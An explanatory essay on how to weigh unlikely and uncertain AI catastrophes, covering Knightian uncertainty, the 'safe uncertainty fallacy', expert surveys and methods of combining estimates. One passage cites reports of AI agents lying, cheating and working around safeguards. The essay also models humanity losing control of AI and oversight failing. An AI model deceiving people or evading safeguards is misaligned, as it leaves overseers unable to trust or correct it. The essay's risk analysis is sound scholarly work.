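# Weighing unlikely and uncertain AI catastrophes, and whether uncertainty means they are further away

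## Unlikely, uncertain and distant: three different claims

An AI catastrophe is an event, with artificial intelligence among its main causes, that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes people's control over their future. Some writers count only human extinction. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no past frequency to consult, and people who have thought hard about the risk disagree about both its likelihood and dates. Much of the disagreement about dates concerns transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Its arrival date is the unknown year in which AI first reaches that level. A catastrophe, if one comes, has a separate arrival date.

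People who think the danger can wait usually give one of three reasons: a catastrophe is unlikely, nobody knows how likely it is, or it is far in the future. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, but people tend to confuse them in conversation.

Suppose a town lies below a dam that is one of several hundred of the same design, and engineers who have watched them all for decades count about one failure for every thousand years of service. Failure in any given year is improbable, and its probability is well known, but it isn't distant, because the dam is as likely to fail this winter as in any other. A second town lies below an old earth dam with no surviving drawings and a wet patch spreading at its foot. One engineer puts the chance of collapse this winter at 2 percent, another at 60, and they cannot agree on what is inside the embankment. The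 probability is poorly known, but nobody could honestly tell the town that collapse is improbable or a matter for the next generation. A third town's dam has steel gates that rust at a rate the owner measures every year, and they will give way in about eighty years unless someone replaces them. That failure is close to certain, well understood and distant. The first town needs an evacuation plan, the second needs somebody to dig into the embankment (and probably to lower the water in the meantime), and the third needs to save money for new gates.

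### Degrees of belief, risk and uncertainty

The two engineers at the earth dam can give different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake. A probability of this kind expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Frank Knight, an American economist, illustrated the point in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) with two men and the same urn. One man knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while the other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet on red, the first must act as if the chances were even and the second as if they were three in four. If the first man looks inside without counting, he can form an estimate that is better than ignorance but worse than a count. Knight did not think that all probability was a matter of ignorance, but he granted that people making a decision have to act on whatever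 probability they have.

Knight is better known for separating risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any other to form such a group. Rose gives an example of each in *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*. In the first, a hundred quarries each have a 75 percent chance of making $1,000 in a year and a 25 percent chance of losing $1,000. If the owners pool their results, each can count on roughly $500, and the risk nearly vanishes. In the second, a great-aunt is cooking the family's Thanksgiving turkey for the first time, so she has no past results from which to estimate her chances and no similar cases to pool with.

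Knight thought that people still judge probabilities under uncertainty. He wrote that a business owner deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no valid way to calculate the chance of error, but he insisted that the owner judges that chance all the same. For someone who faces just one isolated case, he wrote, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether anybody can measure the odds. Measurability matters when people can group cases, as insurers do, and Knight found it hard to imagine a sensible person treating any decision as wholly isolated, except one that staked the person's whole fortune or life. A global catastrophe fits that exception well, because there are no other humanities to share the loss. Knight's distinction is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise probability for such a risk, but a poor reason to give no probability at all.

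Planners now use a stronger term, deep uncertainty. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, applies it where the parties do not know or cannot agree on how actions lead to consequences, what probabilities to use, or which consequences matter and how much. A set of course notes, *Deep Uncertainty*, ranks examples by how uncertain they are. Storm surges with very long records are near the bottom, the future price of carbon is higher because experts have to judge the probabilities, and the long-term effect of AI on society is an example at the top. Specialists in AI risk agree with that ranking of AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that in catastrophic AI risk both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main quantities are often in dispute. The engineers at the earth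 dam have the same problem, since they disagree about what the embankment is made of as well as about the odds.

### Spreading belief over time

An engineer who does not know when a dam will fail can still assign a probability to each possible year and to "never". These probabilities form a distribution and add up to 100 percent. The median is the date by which the dam is as likely as not to have failed. Spread is how widely the distribution extends around the median. A second engineer with the same median but less confidence would put more probability on very early and very late years.

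The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. If a dam has a steady hazard rate of 2 percent, it has an even chance of lasting about 34 years and an 18 percent chance of failing within the first ten. An engineer who reports only the median of 34 years is correct, but may well leave listeners believing that the next decade is safe. Hazard rates can also change, rising as concrete ages or falling after repairs.

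An AI catastrophe is "improbable" if most of the probability is assigned to its never happening. It is "distant" if the probability assigned to actual dates falls on late ones. It is "poorly known" if informed people would give very different probability distributions for when it will happen, or if one person would substantially revise theirs after a small piece of news, whatever shape those distributions have.

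### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The disputed inference is that things will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen, or that a catastrophe isn't coming soon because nobody knows when it would come. Scott Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. "MR" stands for Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economist Tyler Cowen.

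Alexander writes that for years people treated ignorance about AI timelines as grounds for calm, and that since 2017 AI has moved faster than most of them expected. Events sometimes happen soon even when nobody has any idea when to expect them. One such surprise is enough to show that not knowing the date of an event does not imply that it is distant. It does not show that ignorance favours early dates, and arguing from "nobody knows when" to "any day now" would be the same error in the other direction. Working out how uncertainty affects the odds for the next few years takes some mathematics.

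His main target was a post that Cowen published in March 2023. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, described the post in *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) as aimed at people who make broad judgements about whether the new technology is good or bad. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that most living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end that. He says nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would do, and nobody now can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He thinks the proper attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than the slow way in which a society holds together, so the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier they become. He writes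 that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine, and that "we should take the plunge".

"Distant" can mean unlikely or far off. Cowen's context suggests he means unlikely, but he doesn't say how unlikely. Alexander asks whether it means 33 percent (his own figure for human extinction from AI), 5 to 10 percent, or 1 percent. The question is fair, because people use such words for very different probabilities. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, charted the numbers that people attached to "likely" and "not likely" when the question was whether a substance causes cancer in humans. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied by a factor of ten thousand, and the ranges for the two expressions overlapped.

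Alexander objects to Cowen's argument but allows that its conclusion may be true; by his own estimate, humanity is more likely to survive than not. He could not find a strong version of the argument, so he tried three different versions.

**A low base rate.** Cowen may mean that events that kill everyone are extremely rare, so predicting one requires strong support, which radical uncertainty rules out. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view. It argues that because humans have never gone extinct, the base rate of extinction is zero, and any estimate of the threat from technology should start there, though it concedes that the past offers only mild comfort.

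Alexander replies with the example of an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. No base rate exists for that, and people who look for one can find whichever rate they like. None of a hundred major inventions since the start of farming killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But he says that about a dozen times, one human-like species gave rise to a cleverer one, and the older species disappeared every time, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. The second comparison is shaky, because *Homo habilis* did not build *Homo erectus*, and slow descent is a poor model for a product that engineers design and test. Alexander's point still holds, though, because the estimate depends on which comparison people choose.

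The more reassuring comparison, with past inventions, also proves less than it seems. If each of a hundred inventions had carried an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a 5 percent risk per invention, but very little evidence against a 1 percent risk. And whatever the odds were, no historical record could include human extinction, because no one would be left to write it.

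Another argument would be that the future could go a hundred ways, that extinction is one of them, and that its chance is therefore 1 percent. In the starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, long dead or short of uranium. By listing more than 200 such possibilities, anyone could push the chance of an attack below half a percent without learning anything about aliens. The argument depends on treating every possibility as equally specific and equally likely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) discussed the same difficulty in climate science. It observed that a single detailed scenario has an infinitesimal probability among infinitely many futures, but that people can still judge it more or less likely than another if each stands for a cluster of similar ones. Similarly, a dam can fail through overtopping, seepage, an earthquake or a jammed gate, in thousands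 of detailed ways that are each very improbable, but the town needs to know their combined probability. So Cowen can be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but that doesn't tell us how likely catastrophe or survival is overall.

Equal odds are sometimes reasonable. A reader of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* objected that someone who truly cannot do better than one chance in *n* for each of *n* outcomes has a legitimate distribution and can calculate with it. The difficulty is choosing *n*, and it affects Alexander's own conclusion that total uncertainty about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", calls for a probability of 50 percent. A person who knew nothing about dams and followed that rule would give 50 percent to "it fails this year" and 50 percent to "it fails this century", which is consistent only if the other ninety-nine years carry no risk.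 Knight's first gambler can use even odds because he knows that there are exactly two colours. For AI, the rule is more useful as a challenge than as an estimate, because anyone who believes the risk is far below 50 percent is relying on some reason other than ignorance and ought to state it.

Alexander argues that a danger shouldn't count as zero just because it is unproven. His example is the early coronavirus outbreak, when doctors found no study of transmission between humans and announced that there was no evidence for it, although there was no evidence against it either. In such cases a person has to guess, usually from a base rate. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most drugs don't. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the dispute over the burden of proof "null hypothesis football", with one team assuming zero risk until someone demonstrates danger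 and the other assuming danger until someone demonstrates safety. A sceptic in the same discussion defended "zero" as ordinary shorthand for a probability too small to matter.

That is a fair way to talk, but the estimate has to come before the rounding. How small a chance must be before it can be ignored also depends on the stakes, and in Pascal's mugging a tiny chance of an enormous loss could dominate every decision. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes Cowen telling an interviewer that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, but someone who puts the chance at 20 percent is not convinced either.

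### What a defender of Cowen can answer

The best defence of Cowen's argument starts with passages that Alexander does not quote. Cowen expects a large absolute amount of harmful disruption, supports work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has funded some of it. He also anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long calm is ending anyway and other countries will build AI if America doesn't. He sees no prospect of international agreement. On this account, every option is uncertain, including restraint, so uncertainty alone is not a reason against going ahead.

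This argument is different from the one Alexander attacks, and better. It concerns what to do, and would hold even if the risk were high. But it also depends on estimates, chiefly that slowing down would not make a catastrophe much less likely and that states will not cooperate. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, imperfectly, which may cover the politics of the next year or two. It is harder to see how a radical agnostic could justify predictions beyond that.

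A defender could also say that Cowen's optimism rests on experience. In the discussion below Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), one commenter took Cowen's core point to be that modern civilisation grew by letting people act on their own judgement in the face of the unknown, and should continue with what has worked. That record is some evidence, but it comes from technologies whose damage people could survive and repair. It applies to AI only if the same is true of AI, which is the point in dispute. Cowen's suspicion of gloomy reasoning is a stronger argument. If long chains of argument about the future tend towards disaster because disaster is easy to describe, readers should discount them. Another commenter in that discussion replied that people who doubt their model are left with whatever they believed before building it, which is comforting only if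 that earlier belief was comforting.

Ngo also describes a habit of reporting that may explain why sensible people fall into the fallacy. Some people report what their model of the world implies, while others first allow for the chance that the model is flawed in ways they cannot foresee, or that the question is badly posed. An honest report of the second kind might give 20 percent to catastrophe, 30 percent to no catastrophe, and 50 percent to "my way of thinking about this may be wrong". In practice, Ngo writes, people often add that last 50 percent to whichever side does not bear the burden of proof. The listener then hears a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if that side is "no catastrophe", and 70 percent if it is "catastrophe". The speaker's beliefs are the same in both cases, and the 50-point difference comes from a convention about who has to prove what.

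A planner who wants to avoid that has to estimate how large the risk is, with a margin of error, and when it might arise, then check how accurate AI forecasts have been so far. The planner then has to decide how much weight to give such an uncertain risk and whether to act now or later. Small failures will occur along the way, and the planner will have to judge which of them are warnings of a large one.

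## Putting a number on the risk and allowing for error in it

A probability of AI catastrophe is hard to use unless the person giving it says which event they mean, by what date, and under what conditions. Public statements often leave one of these out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his warning alongside estimates from three other researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, thought the chance of human extinction within the next decade was above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent and gave no date.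 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Those figures do not show which of the three is the most pessimistic. Suppose Williams gave regulation or a slowdown an 80 percent chance and thought the risk would then be only 5 percent. His overall estimate would be 18 percent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5). If he thought both were very unlikely, it would be close to 70 percent.

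The period a probability covers matters just as much. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press report on a survey of experts in late 2025, notes that many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If that five-year risk stayed the same until 2100, the total chance of catastrophe would be nearly 80 percent. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over the rest of the century is only about 0.7 percent in any five-year period.

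People in the field use "p(doom)" for different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. The same people's estimates can change greatly with the threshold for harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a standing panel that answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

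### What surveys and forecasting panels have found

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is newer and includes superforecasters, people who made consistently and unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential-risk work polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers.

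| Who answered | Event | Deadline and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, slow AI progress | 2% |
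| Panel experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, rapid AI progress | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |

Much of the variation in the last column comes from who was asked. The summit drew people who had already decided that these risks were worth a career, and even their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found something similar at Harvard, where the audience's median fell in the 40 to 60 percent band before the event. The paper adapted its question from the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers answered the version in the table. It attributes most of the gap between the two groups to the self-selected audience, along with the changed wording and more than two years of AI progress.

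Wording also affected the answers in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers saw four different questions about extinction or a similar outcome. The median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That event is narrower than AI causing the same outcome in any way, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a planner should assume that phrasing alone can change an estimate by a factor of two. The effect can be much larger with the general public. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, answers were a few percent if people had to give a percentage, and far below one in a million if they had to complete the phrase "one in ...".

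Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected that the survey's questions assume human-level AI, which some researchers doubt will ever exist. This is a good objection to the questions about what would follow from such AI, but a weaker one to the question in the table, which mentions only "future AI advances", so a doubter can answer zero. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". The two findings can both be true, since a person may give extinction a 5 percent chance when asked and still worry mainly about other things.

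The 2026 panel has the advantage of giving separate risk estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the medians for 2030 are 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one, a factor of more than twelve. The panel measures the risk in deaths, so its estimates exclude a permanent loss of human control in which few people died.

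To get a single figure from these forecasts, a planner has to weight each one by the chance of its scenario. If rapid progress has a one in four chance and slow progress is the only alternative, the risk by 2100 comes to about 4 percent. A planner can easily use the wrong number for that chance. The institute's first report on the panel presented 23 percent as the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An average answer of 23 percent could mean that the experts all expect a split panel, or that they see a 23 percent chance that the panel will unanimously choose the rapid scenario. A reader pointed out the mistake in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the wording.

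The 2022 tournament is now mainly of historical interest, because its 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31 of that year, a month before ChatGPT appeared, but no later exercise shows more clearly how persistent the disagreement is. The experts' median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 9 percent. For extinction from AI, the middle 90 percent of all nonzero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent. Participants had months to argue and earned rewards for persuading one another, yet few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in spring 2023 with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it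 at 0.12 percent.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI (below 0.01 percent), Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer (10 to 20 percent), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 percent). It warns that they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

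Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a spread like that means the numbers shouldn't be used to set policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can get a probability in three ways. Insurers count past cases, while astronomers use theory, estimating the chance of an asteroid strike from what they know about orbits and craters. Where neither is possible, people rely on personal judgement. AI extinction has no past cases and no tested theory, so every published figure, however precise, is a judgement.

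Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can check whether forecasters are any good at estimating such risks. A strong record on elections and wars shows little about skill with very improbable events. Suppose one forecaster gives every unlikely disaster a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.01 percent. If none of the disasters happens, it takes about 300 independent questions before the first forecaster begins to look clearly wrong, and there are not 300 comparable disasters to ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who find the danger convincing are more likely to study it. They argue that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. They want governments to choose measures that are worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

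The political argument is the strongest part of their case. They are also right that the forecasters' skill is untested, but this applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is no better tested than the experts' 3 percent. An official who rejects both estimates and changes nothing is still making a bet, as Knight's factory owner does.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor more than most people who share her level of concern do, although she disagrees strongly with them about the risk. She compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours that may be informative, because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse, and scientists refuse to build on arguments that only some of them find persuasive. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity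 would warm the planet, and by her reckoning a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. But she expects that governments that stopped insisting on scientific evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI laws.

She worries that with AI we may not have eighty years. She gives the example of a randomised trial by her colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When the researchers tried to test tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their usual work without AI. The published result was out of date within months. Still, Cotra thinks there is "a shot" at a consensus strong enough to support technical standards in time. Questions that were speculative ten years ago,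 such as whether anyone would let AI agents run unsupervised on the internet, now have answers, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. One reader asked her how big the shot was, and it is fair to ask the same of anyone who relies on it.

Cotra's comparison suggests that different decisions need different kinds of evidence. Laws that restrict people need evidence that sceptics can inspect. A planner deciding how much to spend on monitoring, or which contingency plan to write first, can use a rough personal probability, as long as its event, deadline and conditions are specified and nobody presents it as a measurement.

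### Building the number from parts

Engineers usually analyse an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to do this for a complex system. Its analysts identified combinations of component failures and human errors that could damage a reactor core, gave each failure and error a probability, and combined the probabilities. The method works when people can list the ways a system fails, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but specialists have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

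In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines one attempt to put a number on the risk from AI, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. In their model, humanity has four layers of protection. Science may hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI may have goals that do not lead it to destroy us, or people may be able to detect and disable the systems that would. Doom requires all four layers to fail. Someone with no idea how good each layer is might give it a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, which makes doom 6.25 percent likely (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

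Grossi objects that the layers are less independent than they look. The best way to oversee very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. If half of oversight's 50 percent chance of success depends on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25 percent when alignment fails. Accounting for this raises the probability of doom to about 9.4 percent. Also allowing for oversight that depends on banning the research raises it to 10.4 percent. Both increases come from changes to the model's assumptions, without any new evidence about AI.

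He then adds a layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If this layer has even odds of working, it halves the original 6.25 percent chance of doom. If it contains four separate possibilities, each with even odds, the chance drops to 0.39 percent. Protective measures can also interfere with one another. Grossi imagines a warning event that leads humanity to try to ban advanced AI, and funding for research dries up. A powerful system still arrives, though more slowly, and people have only outdated means of controlling it.

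Grossi goes too far in concluding that the risk of doom probably can't be given as a specific number or even a range, only as a value that depends on what one assumes about the unknown layer. His figures run from 0.39 to 10.4 percent because he gives even odds to every item on each list he uses. As with a list of ways a dam can fail, equal odds mostly reflect how someone drew up the list. An analyst who has reason to think some layer is weak doesn't have to start from 50 percent. But Grossi's argument does show that an estimate built from steps depends on which steps are listed and how they are connected, so anyone publishing one should show how it changes when the list changes.

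*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) aims to lengthen the list of disasters that analysts can price. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past losses can price only the first kind. The paper proposes that one team keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the cycle repeats.

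The US government already does something like this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning with a light wind from the southwest. In the simplest insurance model, the expected loss per year is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss from each. An AI-assisted attack expected once in 200 years, with an average loss of $400 billion, would cost $2 billion a year on average.

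Keeping the two teams apart matters because a vivid story feels likely, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Underwriters who did not write the scenario can more easily resist this effect, and the authors expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. The proposal looks most useful for large but limited disasters, where underwriters can draw on experience with cyberattacks, pandemics and power cuts. They have no comparable experience of humanity losing control of its future, so for that risk the scenarios would be more useful than the prices.

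### Which average a decision needs

In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the question in the table was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Anyone who quotes "the researchers' estimate" has therefore chosen between the median and the mean, often without noticing.

If three specialists put the risk at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, the median is 1 percent. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 1.3 percent, and the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 7 percent. A planner could therefore summarize the same three estimates as about one in a hundred or about one in fourteen, depending on the method.

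If the planner thinks that one of the specialists is right but has no idea which, the answer is about 7 percent. The problem is like picking one of three bags at random and drawing a ball from it. Each bag holds 1,000 balls, with 1 red ball in the first, 10 in the second and 200 in the third. All 3,000 balls are equally likely to be drawn and 211 are red, so the chance of drawing red is about 7 percent. The median and the geometric mean would both give the wrong odds.

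The geometric mean suits a different situation, where all three specialists measure the same thing with faulty instruments that are as likely to read ten times too high as ten times too low. Multiplying the readings lets these errors cancel. Some disagreement about AI is surely of this kind, since people are bad at telling 0.1 percent from 1 percent. But such errors tend to shrink when people discuss their estimates, and the tournament's participants did that for months without converging. They seem to hold different views of how the world works, which makes them more like the three bags.

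The choice matters a great deal for *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Froolow. It takes a model in which several things must all go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe, and collects many people's estimates for each step. It then draws one estimate at random for each step, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, rather than multiplying the average estimates. Most of the results are low, and their geometric mean puts the risk at about 1.6 percent. The essay presents this as a sign that ordinary estimates make the risk look larger than it is because they ignore uncertainty about each step.

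A small example shows where the reduction comes from. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and for each one the estimate is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 percent. Drawing one estimate at random for each step and multiplying them gives 51.2 percent one time in eight, 12.8 percent three times in eight, 3.2 percent three times in eight, and 0.8 percent one time in eight. The arithmetic mean of these results is still 12.5 percent, but the geometric mean is 6.4 percent. The reduction therefore comes entirely from using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean. People who give a high estimate for one step probably tend to give high estimates for the others, which would raise the arithmetic mean above 12.5 percent.

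The essay takes its title from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper about why we see no alien civilisations. That paper estimates the chance that we are alone, so it makes sense to look at how much of the distribution lies near zero. In the AI model, however, every result is a probability of catastrophe, so anyone deciding how much harm to expect has to take the arithmetic mean of those probabilities.

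Froolow is right that the average leaves out useful information. In the small example, the risk is 3.2 percent or lower in half the cases, while the one case in eight with a risk of 51.2 percent accounts for about half of the average. Finding out which case we are in could be very valuable. Until we know, a decision that weighs probability against harm needs to use the arithmetic mean.

But one extreme answer can dominate the arithmetic mean. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration average 10 percent arithmetically but only about 1.5 percent geometrically, and nearly all of the 10 comes from the concerned group. The remedy is to choose explicitly how much weight to give each view. A planner who gives 45 percent credence to each of the two lower specialists and 10 percent to the highest gets 2.5 percent instead of 7. Other people can then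 dispute those weights, which is harder with a geometric mean because it discounts the high estimate without anyone having to give a reason.

### When the argument behind the number is wrong

Averaging helps when several people disagree, but a single confident estimate needs a correction too. Suppose a careful report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of some disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The figure cannot include the chance that the argument is mistaken.

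Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". The argument is either sound or not, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so P(X) is the probability of X and A together plus the probability of X and not-A together. Each of those is the chance of the case multiplied by the chance of catastrophe within it:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, P(X|A) is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks excellent, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so P(X) is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the report's argument would be far more likely to be flawed than sound.

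One flaw in a thousand is a low estimate. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Calculation errors are more common still. For example, hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Grossi makes a harmless calculation error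 in his paper, describing the move from 6.25 to 9.4 percent as an increase of roughly a third, although it is a half.

The main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars, and one influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. That analysis needed about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

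The reasoning did have a gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that our planet's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They corrected the argument and got an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety case.

The chief worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might make a black hole. "Probing the Improbable" works out what a person would have to believe to find that risk acceptable. If 6.5 billion lives are at stake and the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), must then be below 0.15 percent. The paper considers it overly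 bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Many physicists would say such an argument exists, since the stars would still be there even if a particular calculation about them failed. P(X|not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

Several arguments for safety are less likely to all be flawed than a single one. The CERN safety case had three. The first was that any black holes the collider produced should evaporate. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, we would already have seen the effects in nature. The third was that even if they could lose their charge, the survival of dense stars shows that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, provided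 they do not share a mistaken assumption.

Some critics said that, by this reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. The authors reply that holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two imaginary risks cancel. They also allow for error in their own method. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

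Estimates of AI risk give much higher probabilities and rest on much weaker arguments. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent. A reader finds the reasoning good but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case they would put the risk at 5 percent. The chance that the reasoning is sound adds 0.09 percent (0.9 × 0.1) to the reader's estimate, and the chance that it is flawed adds 0.5 percent (0.1 × 5). The total is 0.59 percent, about six times the analyst's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong.

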